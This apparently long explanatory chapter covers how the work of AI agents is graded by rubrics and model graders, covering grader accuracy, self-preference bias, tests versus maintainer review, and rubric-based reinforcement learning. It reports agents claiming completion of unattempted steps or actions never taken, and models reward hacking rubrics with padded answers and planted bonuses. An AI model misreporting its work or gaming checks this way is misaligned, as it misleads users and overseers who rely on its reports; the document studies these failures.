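Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. After a senior reviewer settled the disagreements, 66.3% of the criteria counted as met. Two people who each said "met" at random 66.3% of the time would both say "met" for 44% of the criteria and both say "unmet" for 11%, so pₑ is about 0.55. This gives the κ of 0.82 that the researchers report, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Even experts with the files in front of them disagreed on about one criterion in 13.

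Simple accuracy would make a careless grader look better than it is. A grader that marked everything as met would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore measured how well each grader found the unmet criteria. *Precision* (P) is the share of reported failures that are real, and *recall* (R) is the share of real failures that the grader reports. The *F1 score* combines them:

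F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Like EvalGen's alignment score, F1 is low if either of its parts is low. The careless grader has a recall of zero, so its F1 is zero too.

The researchers' own grader, Gandalf, marked an average of 828 criteria as unmet per pass through the data. Of these, 716 were actually unmet, a precision of 87%. The data contained 831 unmet criteria, so Gandalf's recall was 86% and its F1 was 0.864. It wrongly rejected 6.8% of the criteria that the agents had met and wrongly accepted 13.8% of those they hadn't, or about five mistakes of each kind per task.

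### What the grader can see

Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf with three existing graders. All four used Gemini 3 Flash but got their evidence in different ways.

| Grader | How it gets its evidence | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks | Cost, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Opens the original files, runs code and chooses its own steps | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |
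| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from the files that changed | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Reads the log of the agent's actions but not the files | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Finds and reads files by following a planned workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |

Access to the original file matters because other versions, such as extracted text, leave out information. For example, an agent might type the correct total into a spreadsheet instead of writing a formula, and the extracted text may look the same either way. A grader that opens the spreadsheet can see that the formula is missing, or change an input in a copy and see whether the total updates.

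On the banking tasks, however, extracted text was nearly as good as the original files. Archipelago's F1 was 0.852, close to Gandalf's, but it cost almost five times as much. AutoRubric was the most expensive because it sends the model the whole log again for every criterion, which made grading the work cost 5.6 times as much as producing it.

The results were different for personal tasks, such as managing a calendar or messaging a contact. Archipelago wrongly failed about half of the criteria that the agents had met, probably because a sent message often leaves no trace in a document. The message appears in the log of the agent's actions, and AutoRubric did well at less than a fifth of Gandalf's cost. The best evidence therefore depends on the criterion, which is why the pay button check uses the shop's database and the returns check uses the page.

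Dücker and colleagues designed both the comparison and Gandalf, the grader that did best in it, and their data on personal tasks isn't public. But they also tested RewardKit, another team's grader that opens the files and chooses its own steps. Its F1 was about the same as Gandalf's, and it cost 24% to 44% less. This suggests that the approach works and doesn't depend on Gandalf itself. The researchers also expected written guidance on banking conventions and access to market-data tools to help, but neither addition made a measurable difference to F1.

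### Evidence the agent didn't write

An agent's statement that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) used a model to sort 648 cases in which an agent had failed the same task three times. In 14.2% of cases, the agent had declared the task complete without attempting some of the required steps. In another 2.5%, it had reported an action it never took.

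Their benchmark of 300 tasks therefore records what happened independently of the agent's own account. It keeps a trace of every action, the logs of the services the agent uses, such as email, and a snapshot of the final files. In one task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people called Zhang. An agent that emails one of them without asking breaks a safety rule, and a program can find the message in the records. Nine of the 14 models tested scored zero on this task in all three attempts.

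Ye and colleagues compared programs that check such rules with a model grader that read the full transcript of each run, including every action, and could also read the programs' code. Across five of the 14 models tested, the grader missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the programs had found and 15 of 118 failures to recover from a technical error. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which method had flagged which case, agreed with the programs on all 12 disputed safety cases. Across all 14 models, the grader missed 37 of 96 safety violations.

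When the researchers gave the grader the services' logs, it still missed the same 12 violations and also raised false alarms on 2 of 50 clean runs. It had both the rule and the relevant record but did not reliably compare them, and it sometimes produced an excuse for the agent's actions. Better evidence helps little if the grader can't apply a rule to it, so it is best to use a program for any rule that a program can check.

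Model graders did much better on the criteria that needed judgment. On a sample of 300, their scores exactly matched human scores 95% of the time. Most of these tasks had a reference written in advance, which probably made grading easier than it would be for "look right".

### Grading how something looks

In the banking study, 406 of the criteria (16.5%) were about visual presentation: fonts, colours, alignment, layout or branding. Gandalf was wrong on 16.1% of these visual criteria, compared with 4.8% of the criteria that only required a figure to match its source. Archipelago was wrong on 16.2% of the visual criteria, AutoRubric on 17.0% and Agent-as-a-Judge on 25.0%.

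AutoRubric never opened the slides or spreadsheets, yet it surprisingly did almost as well as a grader that could open them, so lack of access can't be the main problem. The model may be bad at judging a layout even with the file open. The bankers may also have disagreed more about appearance than about numbers, but the study gives only one agreement figure for all the criteria combined.

*WebMMU* (2025) includes a test closer to the checkout page. Models built web pages from mock-ups, and the researchers compared a model grader's ratings of 100 examples with human ratings. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment, where 1 would mean the same order. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, 0.33 means that the grader and a person would put two pages in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50%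 for guessing. When the task was to edit a page's code, human experts agreed with 91% of the grader's assessments.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected people's choices between pairs of web pages and tested whether models would make the same choices. Some of the models could use the pages as well as look at them, but the study still found a "significant gap" between the models and human experts. Both studies date from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

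A detailed rubric seems to help graders. *WebVR* (2026) tested three model graders on web pages that other models had recreated from videos. Without a rubric, the graders' scores were inflated and so close together that it was hard to tell good pages from bad ones.

Ye and colleagues also used narrow visual criteria. In one task, an agent watches a video and draws a floor plan of the place it shows. The reference lists nine objects, the number of each, and ten facts about their relative positions. A grader can check the drawing against this list without deciding whether the floor plan is good. The grader's scores matched people's 95% of the time on 100 criteria from tasks involving images, documents, video and web pages.

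The two judged checks on the checkout list differ in the same way. The "obvious next step" check has a right answer, which is the pay button. The "same shop" check is more like rating a layout, so the owner shouldn't rely on a model's verdict without first testing the model on a few pages they have already judged.

### When a model grades its own work

A separate grading agent, like the one in the museum website experiment, can still favour the work if it runs on the same model as the builder.

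*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether models favour their own answers to medical questions. A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

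Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The models may give higher grades to the kind of answer they tend to write, whether or not they identify it as their own. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias, and the researchers doubt that better rubrics would do much to control it.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think that a criterion's wording affects grader bias. On the HealthBench medical conversations, graders especially favored their own answers on criteria that described a fault to avoid, but showed comparatively little bias on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. So a narrower criterion may reduce the bias without removing it.

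Claw-Eval found mixed evidence that graders favor their own model. In its 38 conversation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the user and grades the agent. Ye and colleagues gave both roles to Gemini 3.1 Pro and then to GPT-5.4, and reran the tasks with three models as the agent. Claude came first under every grader, and its lead was no bigger when it was the grader. GPT-5.4 seemed to benefit from grading itself. When it replaced Claude as user and grader, its own success rate fell by 13 percentage points, while the other two models' rates fell by an average of 25. When Gemini was the grader, its success rate fell slightly more than the others'. However, each task is worth 2.6 points, and changing the simulated user also changed the conversations.

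Using a grader from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee fair grades. The owner can check for favouritism by grading a few pages without knowing which model made them, then comparing those grades with the grader's.

### Asking the grader more than once

If a grader sometimes makes mistakes, the owner might run it several times and see whether the verdicts agree. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested how much this repetition reveals. Four models each graded each of 320 short texts, a mix of performance reviews and career statements, 90 times with the randomness setting at zero. On average, the graders repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time.

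Their reasons were much less consistent. Shergadwala grouped the reasons that matched and measured the share in the largest group. For a word limit, this share was only 19% for the reviews and 30% for the career statements. A grader might pass a text because it had 185 words, and later pass the same text because it had 192. At least one count must be wrong, but both are under a limit of 200, so the verdict is the same. The error would matter only for a text close to the limit.

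It is less worrying for a grader to give different reasons on different runs when the criterion is about style. A grader might cite the word "transform" as evidence of an action-oriented statement on one run and "lead" on the next, and be right both times. When the criterion asked for something specific, such as two skills from a list, the reasons usually matched more than 90% of the time. The study used older models and measured only consistency, so a perfectly consistent grader could still be wrong every time. Shergadwala advises using code for anything that can be counted.

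Averaging several gradings can still help when the scores vary. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model scored a successful attempt at a Terminal-Bench task higher than a failed attempt at the same task. A single grading ranked 74.7% of the pairs correctly, and the average of 16 gradings ranked 77.5% correctly. Most of the improvement came from the first few repeats. Averaging reduces random errors, but on the harder pairs the grader tended to make the same mistake each time.

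Grading on several criteria helped by a similar amount. The researchers split correctness into three criteria: whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of errors. Using any one criterion, the grader ranked between 75.2% and 76.4% of the pairs of attempts correctly. Combining all three raised this to 78.3%. These figures don't show how often the grader would correctly judge whether a single attempt met a single criterion, because they only measure how well it ranks two attempts.

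Kwok and colleagues also changed how they read the scores. A model that gives a mark from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each possible mark but normally reports only the most likely one. When two attempts to speed up a database query were graded this way 100 times, they tied 88 times and the better attempt won the other 12. The researchers then used a 20-point scale and averaged the possible marks, weighted by probability. The better attempt won 77 times and the worse one 23 times. This helps someone who has to choose one of the two. For acceptance, though, a tie at least shows that the grader can't tell the attempts apart, and the new method replaced some ties with wrong answers.

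The number of criteria a grader receives at once also affects its accuracy. *RubricEval* (2026) found that graders were more accurate when they took one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist, and when they explained their reasoning. Dücker and colleagues found that smaller groups of criteria helped only up to a point. Gandalf's F1 was 0.858 with 64 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with 4. Groups of 4 also cost nearly three times as much as groups of 16, because the grader had to keep reopening the same files.

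### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate adds up when every check must pass, as with the nine checks on the checkout page, and a longer list makes this much worse. If a grader falsely rejects 2% of the criteria that the work meets, each independently of the others, flawless work fails a list of n compulsory criteria with probability:

P(fail) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that work meets, and its errors are independent, flawless work will fail at least one of 27 criteria 42% of the time. With 104 criteria, the median number in the banking study, it will fail 88% of the time. To reduce that failure rate to 5%, the grader could wrongly reject only about one criterion in 2,000. Gandalf's false reject rate was 6.8%, so if its errors were independent, a flawless set of banking files would pass all 104 criteria about once in 1,500 attempts.

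Independence is a strong assumption, because a grader that can't open a spreadsheet may wrongly fail 30 criteria for that one reason. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer deliverables. For 27 criteria, the share of flawless work that fails could be anywhere from 2%, if all the errors fall on the same deliverables, to 54%, if none of them overlap. The owner can estimate this share by running the whole list on several pages already known to be good.

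Gandalf falsely accepted 13.8% of the unmet criteria, so if a deliverable had one fault, there would be about a one in seven chance of Gandalf missing it. With two faults and independent errors, Gandalf would miss both only about 2% of the time. A long list of compulsory criteria is therefore much better at stopping work with many faults than work with one.

Two graders with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. When Dücker and colleagues ran Gandalf on GPT-6.1-Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, its F1 was only slightly lower, at 0.849, but it falsely accepted just 3% of the unmet criteria and falsely rejected 16% of the met ones. This version would work well for finding faults that a person will then review, but poorly in a system that rejects work after a single failure.

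Grading each criterion three times and taking the majority verdict would reduce errors if the errors were independent. A false reject rate of 2% would fall to about 0.12%, and flawless work would fail the 104-item list about 12% of the time instead of 88%. But Shergadwala's graders almost always repeated their verdicts, so repetition would have changed very little. Using a different model or a different source of evidence is more likely to expose a mistake than asking the same grader again.

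The owner could also set a threshold. If work needed to pass only 99 of the 104 criteria, flawless work would fail about 2% of the time at a false reject rate of 2% per criterion. But work with five real faults could also pass, so essential criteria must still be compulsory. Keeping that group small limits false rejections. With five compulsory criteria and the same error rate, flawless work would fail about 10% of the time, and less often if a program could check them more reliably.

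If a person is available, they can review the failures before the work goes back to the agent. In the banking study, Gandalf marked about 34 of roughly 103 criteria per task as failed, about five of them wrongly. Reviewing only those 34 would take much less time than grading everything, but it would miss the five or so unmet criteria that Gandalf had passed. The reviewer should therefore also check some of the passes, starting with those that would do the most damage if wrong.

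## Does work that passes every check satisfy the person who asked?

Even a grader that made no mistakes would show only that the work meets the listed criteria, and the person who asked for it may want more. Software provides the best evidence on this because many projects have both automated tests and *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes to accept. Researchers can therefore compare test results with a maintainer's decision on the same work.

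### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent never saw the tests these developers had written for each task.

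The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of these attempts had passed every test, but the staff found that the project could not have accepted any of the 15 without changes. They estimated that each of the four would take at least 15 minutes to repair, and 26 minutes on average.

| Problem | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed a test (11) |
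|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 | 7 |

Except for problems with the main function, attempts that passed had these problems about as often as attempts that failed. Only four attempts passed, so this is a rough impression, but it makes sense because the tests covered only what the code did.

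In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. Its function passed all 26 tests and, in METR's view, worked exactly as well as the human version. But the agent had written more code than it needed, hadn't used an existing function in the project that did part of the job, and had fallen short on tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

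The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. A developer who wanted a script for one afternoon might have been happy with the emoji function.

### What maintainers accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study with real maintainers. Merging a PR, or pull request, means accepting a proposed change into a project's code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A solution passes if it satisfies the tests for the fix and doesn't break existing tests.

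Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and nobody told them who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR treated this as the most any author could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than the tests' scores on average (35 points without it), and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

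Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed ordinary bugs. In other cases the maintainers objected only to code quality, for example because the code ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

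A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that work is good, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports new measurements of 30 merged fixes that coding agents wrote to make software run faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. A timed test would have served the maintainers better than reading the code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged fixes by agents, also found that merging was not a reliable sign of code quality.

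### Sound work that fails

Checks can also fail work that would have satisfied the requester. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose problems that were hard for models, so this figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500, though the 362 that weren't reviewed may contain faults too.

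In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, a program that draws diagrams of code had to be changed to include type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a value is, such as text. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the original programmer had picked and that was not in the request. A solution that did the same job under another name stopped with an error before the tests could run. The pay button check on the checkout page would have the same fault if its script could find the button only by the internal name "pay-now".

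In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one original change fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The benchmark's description mentioned only one of them, but its tests checked all three.

Some models passed tests like these anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One needed a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. A pass on a faulty check can mean that the model has seen the answer before.

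METR's maintainers found far fewer false rejects than OpenAI did. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. The samples were very different, since OpenAI looked for flaws among the hardest problems and METR's 31 changes weren't a random selection. The two reviews also used different standards, because METR would count the tests' rejection as correct if a maintainer turned down working code for being badly written.

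In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice in July after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents reviewed these tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

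In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. The agents' review found this problem in only 4.1%. By the time of the audit, the top model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark. Someone would need to recheck those solutions before treating them as finished work.

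### Videos that meet the brief

Tests can measure whether code works, but video editing depends more on taste. In *Timeline-Bench*, Gupta, Arora and Tankala (2026) gave 56 editing jobs to 16 agents, including several that ran on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each job came with raw material and a brief. One brief asked for a sixty-second commercial made from about four hours of interviews and other footage.

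Their tests checked the video's length and format, looked for defects such as long silences or repeated footage, and checked whether the video met specific requests in the brief, such as using a supplied voice-over. Of 896 attempts, 687 (77%) passed every test.

Then 43 professional editors compared each video the agent delivered with a professional's version of the same job, without knowing which was which. They preferred the professional's version in 83.5% of their judgments and the agent's in 11.1%, and had no meaningful preference in the rest. Some of the agent's videos had failed a test. But even if every judgment that didn't favour the professional had gone to a video that passed, the professional's version would still have won about 79% of the comparisons with passing videos.

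A video can lose to a professional's work and still be acceptable, though. The editors also weren't the clients, and they had only a one-line description of the audience and purpose.

Gupta and colleagues added a quality test in which three models rated each video. Only 125 attempts passed this and all the other tests. The researchers had set the pass mark to match the editors' verdicts as closely as possible, so this number is not independent evidence of poor quality. The test ranked the 16 agents much as the editors did (a correlation of 0.93), but on single videos it agreed with the majority of editors only slightly more often than chance (κ = 0.15). An individual editor did no better at matching the majority of the others (κ = 0.14). The editors mostly agreed that the professionals' work was better, but they hardly agreed on where the agents had done well. So it would be hard to predict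 what a particular client will think of a particular video, even with a very good check.

The editors' written reasons suggest that the ordinary tests missed so much because they were designed to catch defects, and a video can have no defects and still be less good than it could be. Of 1,101 notes explaining a preference for the professional's version, 95% praised something in it, while only 44% named any fault in the agent's. The most common reasons were overall polish (53%) and the choice of shots (34%).

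A few of the differences are easy to measure. The agents typically changed shots 0.72 times as often as the professionals, so a client could add a minimum number of cuts per minute to the brief. But this probably wouldn't help much. The researchers estimate that each halving of an agent's cutting rate, relative to the professional's, goes with a drop of 6.6 percentage points in the share of comparisons the agent wins or ties. At 0.72 times the rate, the drop is about 3 points, even assuming the slower cutting caused it.

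### Would a longer list help?

In all these cases, the work may have passed every check and still disappointed because the lists of checks were too short. This explanation fits METR's first study well, because requirements like "add documentation" or "follow the project's formatting rules" are easy to write, and a program can check the formatting. It also fits the changes that METR's maintainers rejected for breaking other code, since another test could have caught the breakage.

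In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to write down the missing criteria. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote criteria for 150 tasks, based on what they would require before merging a change. Some criteria are compulsory (*blockers*), and the rest only affect the score.

In one task, the agent had to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so testing it couldn't have revealed the problem. But if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, which shows that a list of checks can include at least some of what reviewers call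 code quality.

An unstated criterion is fair only if a careful worker could infer it. The request didn't specify how to handle long warnings, just as the request for type hints didn't mention "get_annotation". An agent could work out the reason for the LOG_WARNING rule by thinking about how the code might change, but it had no way to work out the name of a function that somebody else had invented.

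The SWE-bench audits show that simply adding more checks is risky, since many of the faulty tests already required too much. Cognition's task authors therefore tried their checks on a deliberately bad solution and on an unusual but valid one, much as the SWE-Clar team did. The company claims a false accept rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Unlike METR, it doesn't report asking maintainers to review the passing solutions afresh, so it is hard to know how many they would merge. Cognition is also still revising the checks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a version that gives zero to agents that looked up the solution online, and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

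The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark that will be used to test many models, but the owner of a checkout page could build the page in less time.

The other explanation is that no list can capture every part of quality, as Sadler argues about essays. Timeline-Bench supports this better than the software studies do. Gupta and colleagues gave one GPT-6 Astra agent 1,909 words of general advice on editing, which didn't noticeably help. The agent won or tied 24.4% of its comparisons with the advice and 23.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the advice was the same for every job, and criteria written by a client for one particular video might have helped more. "Polish" may also consist of smaller things, such as captions and transitions, that a patient editor could describe.

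Neither explanation accounts for the human-written changes that METR's maintainers rejected. The maintainers accepted only about two-thirds of the human-written changes they reviewed, even though the projects had already merged all of them. Standards may have risen since, or some maintainers may be stricter than others. A longer list of checks can't match a standard that varies between reviewers, but it can record what a particular person has decided.

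When the owner of the checkout page dislikes a version that passed every check, it helps to ask whether the complaint would apply to other pages too. If the agent put the total in small print, the owner can add a check for that. If the page just seems duller than a competitor's, a new rule about colours or animation could reject good pages without making this one any livelier. The owner would do better to ask for another version and choose between the two.

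## What happens when a model is trained against the checks

The shop owner can reject a page that passes every check and ask for another one. But when developers train a model on a list of criteria, the training program changes the model to raise its score without anyone judging whether the score is right, so a gap in the list can affect everything the model produces afterwards.

Developers train models against checks using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the answer. Rubrics let developers use it for work with no answer key, such as medical advice or essays.

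### How a rubric becomes a reward

Training repeats a short cycle. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a grader, usually another model, marks each criterion as met or unmet. The weighted share of points that an answer earns is its *reward*. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

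The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model makes three versions of the checkout page, and the grader applies four checks from the owner's list to each. The pay button check is worth 2 points and the others are worth 1 each.

| Page | Pay button (2) | Contrast (1) | Discount code (1) | Returns line (1) | Reward | Advantage |
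|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.6 | +1.22 |
| C | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0.2 | −1.22 |

The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.163. Page B scored above the average, so the update makes pages like it more likely, even though nobody can pay on it. Page A is the only one that can take money, but it scored exactly the average, so the update doesn't make pages like it more likely. If all three pages had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from them.

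### Early gains

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. Qwen then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

On the HealthBench medical conversations, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Criteria written for each question worked better than one generic list used for every question. In the best version, the grader read the criteria and gave one overall mark instead of adding up points.

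In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, training on plain ratings gave a final score of 23.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 35.9% for rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. Without the reference answers, model-written rubrics reached 32.0%, hardly better than the 31.7% from rating each answer against the reference. So a model can write a useful training rubric, but much of the value seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer.

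GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the HealthBench results, so some of the improvement may come from Qwen learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The multiple-choice gain doesn't have this problem.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares checklists with *reward models*, which learn from people's preferences and score each answer with a single number and no reasons. The researchers took 130,000 requests from real chatbot conversations and had a large model write a checklist for each one after seeing several attempts at answering it, of varying quality. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answer with the higher checklist score in each pair.

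After training against the checklist, the model met 84.1% of the requirements on the InFoBench benchmark, up from 78.1%. On FollowBench, it satisfied every constraint in 75.3% of requests, up from 71.4%. The checklist was the only form of automatic feedback tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks. Training with one of the reward models gave a much better result on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness (44.8% against 36.2%), but lowered the FollowBench figure to 69.5%.

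Even this training went wrong at first, because the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. So the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and suit the context.

Developers have since extended the use of rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to agents, with feedback from subject experts.

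### Higher scores, worse answers

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about the difficulty of steering monetary policy by statistics. *Goodhart's law*, as usually worded today, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a medical answer that reminds the patient to drink water may tend to be careful in other ways too. Once the reminder earns points, the model can add it to every answer, so the reminder no longer indicates care. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score like this without doing what the score was meant to measure.

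*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the change while training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The scores from both graders rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and fell to about 28% by update 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%.

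On science questions, the score Claude gave fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. Claude's marks fell while the other grader's rose. Greater strictness alone wouldn't explain this, because a stricter grader would have given lower marks throughout.

The fault can lie with the grader or the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three stronger models to distinguish between the two. Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated what weighted share of the criteria newly marked as met by the grader, GPT-4o-mini, was rejected by all three models. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the apparent new progress was false. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%.

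Across all runs, about a third of the wrongly given credits went to answers that met only some of the requirements in a criterion. This is a good reason to limit each criterion to one requirement.

With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, the wrong share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, but the rubric was still a problem. When comparing medical answers, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions if it used the rubric, and the untrained model on 78.4% if it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

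About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved this imbalance caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how easy some of the points are to get. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

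The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on the medical rubrics. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria withheld from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

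The same kind of training improved creative writing instead. It raised the corresponding score by 16 points, and two model judges with no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's work. The researchers don't know why. This is mildly encouraging for a request like "look right", which is closer to writing than to medical triage, though a web page also has to work.

These comparisons rely on models as judges, and stronger models can be wrong too. For the science answers, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs, while the other preferred it in about 90%.

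Researchers can run a cleaner test by planting a fault in the grader, because they then know in advance what the grader will wrongly reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave answers a bonus for one of four irrelevant features, such as praising themselves or using certain words. They tried each bonus on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total reward kept climbing while its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

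The hacking began after 68 to 478 updates. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers, since ordinary training then encouraged it too. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without a bonus, but 36.1% after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make the essential checks compulsory. If a broken pay button reduced a page's score to zero, pages A, B and C would score 0.4, 0 and 0, and the update would favour A. But if all three pay buttons were broken, every page would score zero and the model would learn nothing. This could happen often early in training, when the model still makes many mistakes.

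*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a compromise. It put related criteria into two to five groups, and a group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it. Each group also had a *failure clause*, such as a rule that delaying urgent care cancels the group's points. The groups' points were still added together, so success in one group could make up for failure in another.

| Training method | Criteria like those in training | Physicians' separate criteria |
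|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall mark, with the criteria in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |

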